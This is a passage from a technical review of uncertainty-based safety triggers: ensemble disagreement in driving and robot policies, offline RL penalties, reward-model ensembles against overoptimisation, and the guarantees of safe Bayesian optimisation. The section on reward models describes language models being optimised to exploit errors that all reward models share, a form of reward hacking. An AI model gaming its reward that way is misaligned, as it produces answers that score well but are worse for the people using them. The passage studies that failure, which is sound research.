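In another test, a car approached from behind at 55 metres per second in the lane the truck needed for overtaking. The single network changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble also rated the lane change highest, but with a ratio above 0.025, compared with about 0.015 for staying in lane and braking gently. The truck therefore waited and overtook after the car had passed. It did not need the fallback because the threshold applies to each action separately and one acceptable action remained. The margin was small, whereas with oncoming traffic, which differed much more from the training data, the ratio was consistently above 0.2.

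These are single staged scenes, so they show that the trigger can work but not how often it does.

### Intersections and the collisions that remained

In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) counted collisions over many episodes of a car crossing an intersection. The car decided four times a second whether to cross, give way or follow one of up to four other vehicles. In ordinary tests the ratio averaged 0.04 and its 99th percentile was 0.15, so they set the threshold at 0.2. Above that, the car fell back on an emergency version of giving way.

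Without the threshold, the trained ensemble still crashed occasionally in traffic like that in training. With it, there were no collisions in 100 test episodes, although a car with a true collision rate of 3% would also complete 100 episodes without a crash about one time in 20. In one of the crashes without the threshold, the ratio had risen sharply while the car was failing to brake. Hoel and colleagues explain that training seldom updates the networks on rare events, so the trainable networks don't learn to cancel their random priors there. The trigger therefore also detected situations that did occur in training, but rarely.

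They then raised the other vehicles' speed in steps from 10 to 20 metres per second; the training range was 8 to 12. The car used the fallback in more episodes as the speed rose, which prevented most but not all of the collisions. In the highway paper, Hoel and colleagues add that a real vehicle would probably need a separate safety layer underneath the learned driver.

Part of the benefit came from the fallback's stronger braking. In normal driving, the car could brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared and took a second to reach that rate, so it needed about 15 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. The fallback could brake twice as hard with no build-up and needed 5 metres. The single network had no emergency brake, so the comparison may overstate how much the uncertainty score contributed.

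The ratio also depends on the mean of the estimates, not only on how much the members disagree. Reaching the far side earns a reward of 1 and a collision earns −1, so a lower mean indicates a worse expected outcome. If the standard deviation stays at 0.09, a fall in the mean from 0.9 to 0.3 raises the ratio from 0.1 to 0.3. The alarm can therefore go off because the car's prospects have worsened, even if the members disagree no more than before. This may be useful for safety, but it makes the score harder to interpret as a sign of unfamiliarity.

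### Averaging agents and predicting falls

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an ensemble can improve decisions by averaging and warn of danger by disagreeing. In a small grid world with one square of lava, averaging the value estimates of nine networks reduced the share of new levels in which the agent stepped into the lava. In a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin, five agents together did about as well as one, whether they voted or averaged their preferences. They did slightly better than one only when they had trained on ten levels.

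Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference. In the grid world, a fatal move puts the agent in the lava immediately, but in CoinRun the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, unable to change course in the air.

They then tested whether the five agents' estimates of future reward could predict a fall. With $\mu$ for the mean of the estimates and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation, the score was

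$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights. On 1,000 new levels, after training on ten, including $\sigma$ gave better predictions of a fall at the next step than using $\mu$ alone. It helped less when the task was to predict a fall within ten steps, or when the agents had trained on more levels.

An alarm was meant to stand for a call for human help, but Kenton and colleagues only scored the predictions, and no one took over. A correct warning one step ahead would often come when the agent was already in the air. The legged robot had the same problem, since its predicted variance rose after it had jumped.

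### Caution from many reward models

Hoel and colleagues chose both the threshold and the safe action by hand. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) tried to make cautious behaviour emerge without specifying either by hand. In their simplest task, an agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming it correctly and 0 for a mistake. An eleventh action, which amounts to asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training on digits, the agent sees letters or clothing without being told the rewards for them.

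The agent uses 2,000 networks trained to predict the reward of each action. The planning algorithm repeatedly draws $N$ of these networks, finds the $k$ under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy for those. With $k=1$ and $N=20$, the agent prepares for something close to the worst case. The reward for help never varies, so all the networks learn it and agree on it, even for clothing. They disagree about the other ten actions, so the worst-case reward for those is low and help becomes the better choice.

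The most cautious version chose help this often:

| Images | Each image judged alone | All images judged together |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2% | almost never |
| Letters | 68% | 6% |
| Clothing | 89% | 29% |

An agent with a single reward network asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing images. The letters on which the cautious agent did not ask for help included some that look like digits, such as o, s and l.

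The large gap between the columns comes from whether the agent considers the worst case for each image separately or for all images together. Suppose an agent has two clothing images and two reward networks. One network predicts a reward of 0.9 for the agent's best guess on the first image and 0.1 on the second, while the other predicts the reverse. If the agent judges each image separately, the worst case for guessing is 0.1, so it asks for help and gets 0.25. If it judges them together, guessing on both earns an average of 0.5 under either network, so it guesses. A system that plans for its average performance over many unfamiliar inputs can therefore be less cautious than one that judges each input separately.

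The method also needs enough familiar data. In a version with slightly noisy rewards, training on 1% of the digits produced no extra caution, because the networks had not learned that asking for help reliably brings reward. Training on 10% of the digits produced more caution than training on all of them.

In a small driving game, obstacles lay only in the ditches during training and later appeared on the road. Agents that ignored the uncertainty almost always drove at full speed. The cautious agents slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds, because some of the reward networks applied the penalty for obstacles in the ditch to those on the road. If none had, the worst case would have looked as good as the average. The algorithm also needs a table of all possible situations and exact knowledge of how actions change them, so for now it only works on small problems.

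### A capable agent with the wrong goal

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a CoinRun agent that learned the shortcut of running right. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent still ran and jumped well but went past the coin. If its uncertainty score passed a threshold, the agent could ask for help from an expert, a second agent trained with the coin in random places.

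None of the scores came from an ensemble. Five used the agent's own action probabilities or logits, including their entropy. Two came from an anomaly detector, which measured how unusual the image or the agent's internal features were compared with those seen in training.

Over 1,000 levels, the agent always did better when it asked for help than when it never asked. But with the scores based on its actions, it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking equally often at random moments worked clearly better than using these scores and about as well as using the anomaly detector. The improvement over no help therefore came from the expert's skill rather than from well-timed requests.

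To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained switching rules directly on levels with moved coins, which would not be possible in real use:

| The switching rule's input | Asked when a coin was present | Asked when no coin was present |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The rule based on the internal features had instead learned to trigger requests for help near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features did not represent the coin at all, presumably because the agent had never needed it to earn rewards.

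An ensemble would probably have had the same problem, though the researchers did not test one. If five agents all learn to run right, their estimates can agree as they pass the coin, much as all members of the warehouse ensemble relied on blue wrapping. The estimates might start to disagree only at the wall, where running right no longer ends the level.

### Robot policies in 2026

By 2026, researchers were testing triggers on large robot policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, compared two OOD detection scores for choosing which simulated household tasks to hand to a stronger policy. One score was the disagreement between two separately trained policies. The other was the predictive variance of a GP with the Gaussian kernel, fitted to the internal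 features of a single, already trained policy.

The table shows each score's gain over handing off tasks at random, scaled so that a perfect ranking made in hindsight has a gain of 1. The last column comes from a separate experiment with altered camera images, instructions and scenes.

| Score | Across tasks | Within a task | Within a task, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP variance, features near the action output | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
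| GP variance, features of images and text | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Disagreement of two policies | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Count of training demonstrations | 0.52 | 0 | not tested |

Across tasks, counting each task's demonstrations worked as well as any uncertainty score, so the scores mostly identified tasks that the policy had barely trained on. The scores are still useful for a new task, where no count exists. Within a task, all the scores were weak, partly because the same starting position often led to success in one run and failure in the next.

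Altering the inputs made the scores more useful, but even then an unfamiliar input was not always a reason to ask for help. With a blacked-out wrist camera, the ordinary policy succeeded 0% of the time and the stronger one, which had trained on such alterations, 50%. Mild image noise was unfamiliar but harmless. When most of the target object was hidden, the stronger policy did 9 percentage points worse than the ordinary one. The GP's main advantage over disagreement was speed. Scoring 500 starting positions took 0.8 minutes of computation with the faster GP and 38.8 minutes with the two policies.

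On a physical robot arm that was learning to plug in a USB connector, Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, tested an *evidential* critic. This single network predicts the risk of a safety violation and also outputs a variance for its own prediction. If either number is too high for a proposed action, a recovery policy takes over, trained on 200 human demonstrations of how to get out of trouble. The results are averages over three training sessions of three hours each:

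| Version | Unsafe events per session | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 56 | 71% |
| Recovery triggered by an ordinary critic | 35 | 68% |
| Recovery triggered by the evidential critic's risk alone | 32 | 66% |
| Recovery triggered by its risk or its uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

The last two versions differ only in whether the trigger uses uncertainty, so this is unusually clean evidence that an uncertainty score can prevent accidents. Shithil and Liu compared deep ensembles only as detectors. When distracting objects or a new cable layout changed the scene, the evidential critic had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe runs and on unsafe runs) of 74%, compared with 64% for the ensemble. They also emphasise that the critic is faster, taking 2.6 milliseconds to the ensemble's 8.2, but the robot chose an action every 100 milliseconds, so either would have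 been fast enough.

*RESETTLE* (2026) raises an alarm when action disagreement exceeds the 95th percentile of its values on the training data twice in a row. In one setting, it did so in 53% of failed runs and 11% of successful ones. If one run in ten failed, about a third of the runs with an alarm would be failures, and almost half of all failures would raise no alarm.

It is hard to tell whether a call for help was necessary, because the help changes what happens next. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), which trains a robot policy to call a stronger model without using an ensemble, tests this by saving the situation at the first call and letting the robot continue from it five times without help. All 139 episodes without a call succeeded. The robot succeeded in 62.5% of the continuations in one group of tasks, so many of those calls were justified, but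 in 95.8% in another group, where nearly all the calls were unnecessary.

### Disagreement as a penalty during training

Ensemble disagreement can also shape a policy during training. In offline reinforcement learning, developers have only a fixed log of past behaviour. They can train a model of the world on the log and then train a policy inside that model. Where the log has no data, the model may wrongly predict large rewards, and the policy will learn to choose actions that lead to them.

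*MOReL* (2020) prevents this by building a trigger into the model. Several networks predict the next state $s'$ after each action. As *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the practical version, a combination of state and action counts as unknown if

$$\max_{i,j}\ \lVert \hat s'_i - \hat s'_j \rVert > \text{threshold}.$$

The simulated robot then enters a stop state that it can never leave, with a reward of $-\kappa$. Suppose a known route earns 10 and a shortcut through unknown territory is predicted to earn 50. With $\kappa = 100$, the policy learns to take the known route, even if the shortcut is safe. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts this cut-off with MOPO, a method from the same period that lowers the reward instead of stopping. With a graded penalty, the policy could still take the shortcut if the expected gain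 exceeded the penalty.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls MOReL the canonical method of its type. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the stop state but gives it a reward of zero. This deters the policy only if continuing would normally earn more than zero. If every ordinary step has a reward of −1, stopping is the best outcome, and the policy will move toward unfamiliar states.

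### Why an optimiser finds shared errors

Developers of language models have a similar problem. They train a *reward model* on human comparisons of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. Using several reward models might prevent this, because when one scores an answer too highly, the others may not.

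To see the limits of this, write member $i$'s score for an answer $a$ as

$$R_i(a) = R^*(a) + c(a) + d_i(a),$$

where $R^*$ is the true quality, $c$ is an error that all members share and $d_i$ is the member's own error. Averaging and a penalty on disagreement act only on the $d_i$. An answer with a large positive $c$ gets a high score from every member and no penalty, so an optimiser that searches widely enough will favour it.

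Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good, each member's errors are normally distributed with variance 1, and a quarter of that variance is shared by all members. The answer that a single member rates highest is overrated by 3.2 on average. Choosing by the average of five members reduces this to 2.0. Even with infinitely many members it would be 1.6, because averaging doesn't remove the shared error.

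In this example, a penalty on variance would not help. When the members' own errors follow the same bell curve for every answer, the average of those errors is independent of their spread, so the members disagree no more on the winning answer than on any other. The penalty helps only if the members' own errors are larger on some answers than on others, as one would expect when some answers are less familiar.

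### Experiments with reward-model ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges to label the training data, then trained five smaller reward models on those labels. The smaller models differed only in the random initialisation of their last layer and the order of their training data. The optimiser used the five models' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

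When the optimiser picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious scores prevented overoptimisation. Final quality was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With wrong labels, the plain average still led to overoptimisation.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious scores reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed that penalty to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality. With noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on their average, but only by about 20% when it trained on the score with the variance penalty. The members' errors evidently varied between answers, so the variance penalty could change which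 answers scored best.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They built 25 reward models for each task and model size by combining five pretraining runs with five rounds of fine-tuning. On familiar data all 25 were about equally accurate, but they diverged on the answers that an optimised language model produced, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. For summaries chosen from a set of candidates, they measured how often the choice beat a summary from the original model:

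| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% |

Even the most varied ensembles shared some errors. After a chatbot was trained by reinforcement learning with one of them, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the original. When factual accuracy was the goal, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All members rewarded these patterns, so the ensemble did too. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimisation moves the answers into regions where every member extrapolates in the same wrong way. They recommend methods that explicitly represent distance from the training data.

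The two papers conflict partly because they define true quality differently. Coste and colleagues treat the large reward model's scores as true quality, so any bias in that model counts as quality too. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and added a separate language model as a judge, which was not trained on the preference data. Its ratings showed more overoptimisation than those of a large reward model trained on the same data as the ensemble.

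Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that reward models learn only from comparisons between answers to the same question, so each model can add its own constant to all its scores for that question. If one model scores two answers 1 and 2 and another scores them 11 and 12, both give the same difference, but the lowest score for each answer comes from the first model and the variance is 25. The researchers therefore train the models to keep their scores centred near zero, and only then combine the scores.

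Later work has mostly reduced the computation these ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one network three output layers and finds that this performs about as well as three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) also lists ensembles that add small trainable parts to a shared network and methods that average several models' weights. Sharing a pretrained network saves computation but loses the variety that comes from pretraining each model separately, which helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

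### When the triggers worked

The unfamiliar inputs in the highway trial were easy to detect. The networks received other vehicles' relative speeds, scaled so that training values lay roughly between −0.5 and 1. The stationary vehicle gave −1.25 and the speeding car at least 1.5. Relative speed also affected the reward, so the networks had learned to use it, and their estimates could diverge when it left the usual range. The moved coin was just as visible to the agent, but nothing the agent had learned depended on the coin.

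The trials also differ in timing. Hoel and colleagues, like Shithil and Liu, score each action before the vehicle or robot takes it. When its sensors detected the stationary vehicle, the truck still had almost five seconds before it had to brake hard. Kenton and colleagues score the situation after the agent has acted, which is too late to prevent a mistaken jump.

How well an ensemble works also depends on where its inputs come from. A language model in training is rewarded for finding answers that all the reward models overrate, whereas other drivers do not choose their speeds to make ten networks agree. An ensemble can therefore be an adequate alarm on a finished policy and still fail as a training target.

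Some of the successes may not have required an ensemble. Trinh and colleagues compared their triggers with random requests, and Keller and colleagues compared theirs with a count of demonstrations. In both cases the simple alternative did about as well or better. Hoel and colleagues did not test a simple alternative, but a rule that made the truck cautious whenever another vehicle's speed fell outside the training range of 15 to 35 metres per second would have detected both the stationary vehicle and the speeding car.

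## Gaussian process error bounds as a safety guarantee

None of the triggers in those trials had a proven limit on how often it would fail. A GP can provide one if certain assumptions about the unknown function hold. Engineers use such limits in *safe Bayesian optimisation*, in which software tunes a machine by testing one setting after another and must avoid unsafe ones. The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015.

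### SafeOpt step by step

Let $f(x)$ be a machine's unknown performance at setting $x$, for instance how steadily a robot balances with a given controller gain. A setting is safe if $f(x)$ is at least some limit $f_{\min}$. SafeOpt starts from one or more settings that engineers already know to be safe, then repeats five steps:

1. Fit a GP to all measurements so far.
2. For every setting, compute a lower bound $\mu(x)-\beta\sqrt{V(x)}$ and an upper bound $\mu(x)+\beta\sqrt{V(x)}$.
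3. Count a setting as safe if its lower bound is at least $f_{\min}$.
4. Among the safe settings, keep those that could be the best and those whose measurement could show further settings to be safe.
5. Test the one with the widest gap between its bounds.

The original version of SafeOpt also uses a known bound on the slope of $f$ in step 3, but a version popular in robotics omits this bound. Unlike a detector with a fixed threshold on variance, SafeOpt allows more uncertainty where the predicted performance is far above the safety limit.

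If the true function always lies between the two bounds, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting. Its safety therefore depends on $\beta$.

### The theorem behind the bound

The theorem measures the complexity of $f$ by its *norm* under the kernel. For a function built from kernel bumps, $f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i k(x,x_i)$, the norm is

$$\lVert f\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)}.$$

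With the Gaussian kernel and length scale 1, the function $2e^{-x^2/2}$ is a single bump with norm 2. Functions with sharper bends have larger norms. The functions with finite norm make up the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, which appeared in the earlier bounds on GP variance.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a version that software can compute, based on a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori. It has three assumptions:

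- The GP uses a kernel whose family contains $f$.
- The norm of $f$ is at most a known number $B$.
- The measurement noise has a known strength, and its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

If the noise is Gaussian and the GP uses its true variance $\sigma^2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lvert f(x)-\mu(x)\rvert \le \beta\sqrt{V(x)}, \qquad \beta = B+\sqrt{\log\det\!\left(I+\frac{K}{\sigma^2}\right)+2\log\frac1\delta},$$

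for all settings and after every measurement at once. The probability concerns only the noise, since $f$ is one fixed function.

The first term of $\beta$ comes from the earlier worst-case argument for noise-free data, which shows that the prediction for a function with norm $B$ can be off by at most $B\sqrt{V(x)}$. The square root in $\beta$ allows for noise. With the Gaussian kernel, $V(x)$ can become tiny in places without data, and the theorem then certifies settings there based on the norm assumption.

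### One numerical step

Suppose an engineer measures a performance of 2 at the current setting, $x=0$, and the limit is 0. The kernel is Gaussian with length scale 1, the noise variance is 0.01, $B$ is 3 and $\delta$ is 0.01. With one measurement, the determinant is $1+1/0.01=101$, so

$$\beta = 3+\sqrt{4.6+9.2} \approx 6.7.$$

| Setting $x$ | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound, $\beta=6.7$ | Lower bound, $\beta=2$ |
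|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.31 | 1.78 |
| 0.2 | 1.94 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.31 | −0.18 | 1.28 |
| 0.8 | 1.44 | 0.69 | −3.21 | 0.06 |

SafeOpt may now test settings up to about 0.27 on either side. It tests one at the edge of this range, where uncertainty is greatest. If the result at 0.27 is 1.9, the safe range on that side grows to about 0.59.

With $\beta=2$, SafeOpt would certify settings up to 0.82 as safe after the first measurement alone. But a function with norm 3 that equals 2 at $x=0$ and −0.085 at $x=0.8$ satisfies every assumption of the theorem and fits that measurement exactly. If this were the true function, SafeOpt could test $x=0.8$, which is unsafe.

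The valid bound is conservative in this example. A function that equals 2 at $x=0$ would need a norm of about 7.5 to reach the limit at 0.27.

### What happens with β = 2

As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theoretical $\beta$ with a rule of thumb, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4. Older formulas for $\beta$ gave values so large that they could prevent exploration. Engineers cannot calibrate $\beta$ on past failures, the way they might calibrate a fallback threshold, because SafeOpt is meant for machines on which even one failure is unacceptable.

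To see whether the shortcut matters, they generated 100 random functions from the Gaussian kernel's family, each with norm 10, and set each safety limit slightly below the function's average value. SafeOpt received the correct kernel and a slope limit 10% above the function's steepest slope, and ran 10,000 times on each function with fresh noise. On the worst function, 28.62% of runs tested an unsafe setting. The average over all 100 functions was 3.95%, but a safety guarantee has to hold for whichever function the engineer faces.

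They also compared valid bounds and LoSBO, a method described below:

| Version | Never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=2$ | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Computed $\beta$, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Computed $\beta$, norm limit 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Computed $\beta$, norm limit 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
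| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

Final performance is how far the chosen setting's value had risen from the safety limit towards the true maximum. With the correct norm limit, the guarantee held in every run, but almost a third of the runs never got beyond their starting settings. Doubling the norm limit raised that share to two-thirds.

With the norm limit set at 2.5, the average share of unsafe runs was below the 1% that $\delta$ allows. But on the worst function, 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe. An engineer who tested the method on a range of typical functions could easily miss this failure.

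### Why nobody knows the norm

Measurements alone give only a lower limit on the norm. The smoothest function that passes through the measurements has the smallest possible norm, and the true function may be more complicated between or beyond them. In the numerical example, a noise-free value of 2 at $x=0$ shows that the norm is at least 2. The norm could still be 3 or 30, and 3 is enough for a function that becomes unsafe at 0.8.

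Mathematicians have several other ways to express the norm. For many kernels, it is a kind of energy that gives extra weight to rapid variation. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed these descriptions and found none that converts realistic engineering knowledge into a value for the norm. For example, an engineer may know that a motor responds smoothly without knowing whether its performance function has a norm of 5 or 50.

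Choosing a very large norm limit does not solve the problem, as the runs with a limit of 20 show, and it is unclear what would count as large. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that methods relying on a norm limit cannot currently ensure safety in practice.

As with other unfamiliar inputs, a guarantee about untested settings needs an assumption that connects them to the tested ones. Newer methods often still assume a known norm. For example, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) changes the requirements on the noise but keeps this assumption.

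### Valid bounds and the wrong length scale

One response is to tighten the theorem's bound enough to make it usable. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, computed $\beta$ from the measurements instead of from a general upper limit on how informative they could be. For functions with norm 2 and 50 noisy measurements, $\beta$ was between 4.2 and 5.0, depending on $\delta$. The true function stayed within the bounds in all repetitions.

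Their 2024 paper restates the formula with a larger noise term when the GP's assumed noise variance is below 1, so some of the earlier values may be too small. Even the smaller values were more than twice the usual constant of 2, and they required the correct norm.

The 2021 paper also considers a Gaussian kernel with the wrong length scale. It proves that if the length scale is too short, the true function still belongs to the kernel's family, and concludes that the bound holds unchanged. This makes sense because a shorter length scale allows more complicated functions.

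The conclusion needs one correction, because $B$ must bound the function's norm under the kernel the GP uses, and shortening the length scale can increase that norm. For example, the function $e^{-x^2/2}$ has norm 1 with length scale 1 but about 1.36 with length scale 0.4. In one dimension, multiplying $B$ by the square root of the ratio of the longer length scale to the shorter one always makes it large enough. In the experiments, the bounds held without this adjustment when the true length scale was 0.5 and the assumed one was 0.2.

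When Fiedler and colleagues swapped the two values, making the assumed length scale too long, 2 of 50 functions broke the bounds more often than the guarantee allows at $\delta=0.1$, and 13 did at $\delta=0.0001$. They found no such failures when they generated the random functions in a different way, so a test can miss the problem if its functions are too easy.

In the analysis by Hadji and Szábo, maximum likelihood also chose lengthscales that were too long. A new version of the theorem that allows for a wrong kernel restored the guarantee, but its bounds were about 95 units wide on average. A function with norm 2 under this kernel always stays between −2 and 2, so bounds this wide are useless for choosing settings.

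The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) still lists conservative bounds, the norm, and the choice of kernel as open difficulties. It also cites safety violations caused by wrong kernel parameters.

### A limit on the slope

LoSBO, the method in the last row of the table, replaces the norm with two quantities that engineers can interpret more easily. One is a limit $L$ on how fast performance changes with the setting, called a Lipschitz constant. The other is a limit $E$ on the size of the measurement error. If a measurement at $x$ gives $y$, then at any other setting $x'$

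$$f(x') \ge f(x)-L\lvert x-x'\rvert \ge y-E-L\lvert x-x'\rvert.$$

LoSBO counts $x'$ as safe if the right-hand side is at least $f_{\min}$. In the numerical example, with a measurement of 2, $L=2$ and $E=0.2$, it would certify every setting within 0.9 of the current one. The function that dips below 0 at 0.8 is now ruled out, because it would have to fall at a rate greater than $L$.

The GP is now used only to choose which safe setting to test next. A poor kernel or an arbitrary $\beta$ can waste tests but cannot make them unsafe, so engineers can tune both freely. The guarantee is also certain rather than probabilistic, as long as $L$ and $E$ are correct.

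However, there is no proof that LoSBO will explore well. It did in the experiments, but Fiedler and colleagues computed $L$ from the test functions, which no one could do with a real machine. They suggest that engineers could instead derive $L$ from physics or accurate simulations.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) reply that finding $L$ is about as hard as finding the norm. In their example, performance changes abruptly where danger begins. Suppose a controller multiplies a deviation by $a$ at every step. After 100,000 steps, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if $a=0.9999$, but grows to about 22,000 if $a=1.0001$. A value of $L$ large enough to cover this jump would prevent almost all exploration.

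### Estimating the norm from data

In the earlier *PACSBO*, three of the same researchers (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) tried to estimate the norm while the machine runs. They train a neural network to predict it from the measurements so far. To check the prediction, the software generates many random functions that fit the same measurements and computes their norms. It accepts the prediction only if the predicted norm exceeds the average of these norms by a margin. If the prediction keeps failing this check, the software multiplies it by a safety factor.

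In an example where the true norm was 1, the check required a limit of at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. PACSBO also tuned a real pendulum's controller over 15 measurements without a failure.

The margin covers the error from generating only a finite number of random functions, but not the possibility that the true function is more complicated than the ones generated. PACSBO assumes that the random functions' average norm is at least as large as the true function's. It acknowledges that some functions violate this assumption and leaves a proof of safety to later work.

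The 2025 paper gives that proof, assuming that the true norm and the random functions' norms are drawn from the same distribution. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low only twice, well within the permitted error. But the test was favourable, because the test functions were random sums of kernel bumps, much like the functions used for the estimate. Tokmak and colleagues accept that their assumption amounts to a prior on the unknown function, so the method replaces a guess about the norm with a guess about which functions are typical.

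The most recent attempt, *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026), estimates the norm without random functions. The method measures a function on finer and finer grids, computes the norm of the smoothest function through the points on each grid, and extrapolates to the limit. Where the true norm was known, the estimates came within about half a percent of it. One estimate intended as an upper bound was slightly too low, at 4.49873 against a true value of 4.49880.

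The method needs noise-free measurements over the whole range, including places that could be unsafe. That works for a fast approximation to an existing controller, which engineers can query on a computer, but not for a robot that might fall over. The method is also limited to problems with few input dimensions and does not cover the Gaussian kernel. Wenzel and colleagues state that the norm problem still has no general solution.

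### Asking for help before a catastrophe

SafeOpt searches for one good setting, but an agent that makes a long series of decisions may need a different action in each new situation, and a single mistake may be irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies such an agent without using a GP. At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action.

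Let $s_t(x,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe on input $x$ at step $t$. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities over all steps. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

The central assumption, *local generalization*, is that an action the mentor chose for a similar input is almost as safe as the right one. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action on $x$, then

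$$\lvert s_t(x,\pi(x)) - s_t(x,\pi(x'))\rvert \le L\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

This is again a limit on how fast something changes, but it concerns the safety of borrowed actions.

Their first theorem shows that this assumption is not enough. If the share of steps on which an agent asks its mentor for help tends to zero, its regret tends to 1 in the worst case, even if the mentor never fails. The proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own right action, so that asking in one section tells the agent nothing about the right action in the others.

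Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and let $L=1$. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and will typically be wrong in half of them. Each wrong action has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its probability of survival is roughly 0.001%.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the regret and the share of steps with a question both tend to zero as $T$ grows. The mentor's behaviour must belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are not catastrophic. For some classes, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in a few places.

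The algorithm uses a standard learning method to propose an action, and the agent occasionally asks the mentor for help at random to improve that method. Before acting, the agent looks for the nearest earlier input on which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that input is farther away than a fixed distance, the agent asks the mentor what to do. The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

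Plaut and colleagues note that an OOD detector's score could replace this distance. An ordinary detector would behave somewhat differently, though, because it would accept any familiar input. With this distance, the agent may still ask the mentor about an input that is close to many earlier ones, if the mentor responded to all of them with a different action from the one the agent is considering.

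The guarantee becomes weak in high dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ for inputs with $n$ dimensions, and the regret shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$. Over a million steps, these rates give questions on 10% of steps and a regret of 0.01 in one dimension, but questions on 72% of steps and a regret of 0.52 in ten dimensions. The regret bound is also proportional to $L$. The algorithm can run when $L$ is unknown, but then no one can calculate how safe it is at a given time.

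The inputs may be features that a network computes, provided that local generalization holds for them. Feature collapse can break that condition. The agent may then act without asking on a dangerous input that requires a different action, and the limit on how bad its mistake can be no longer applies.
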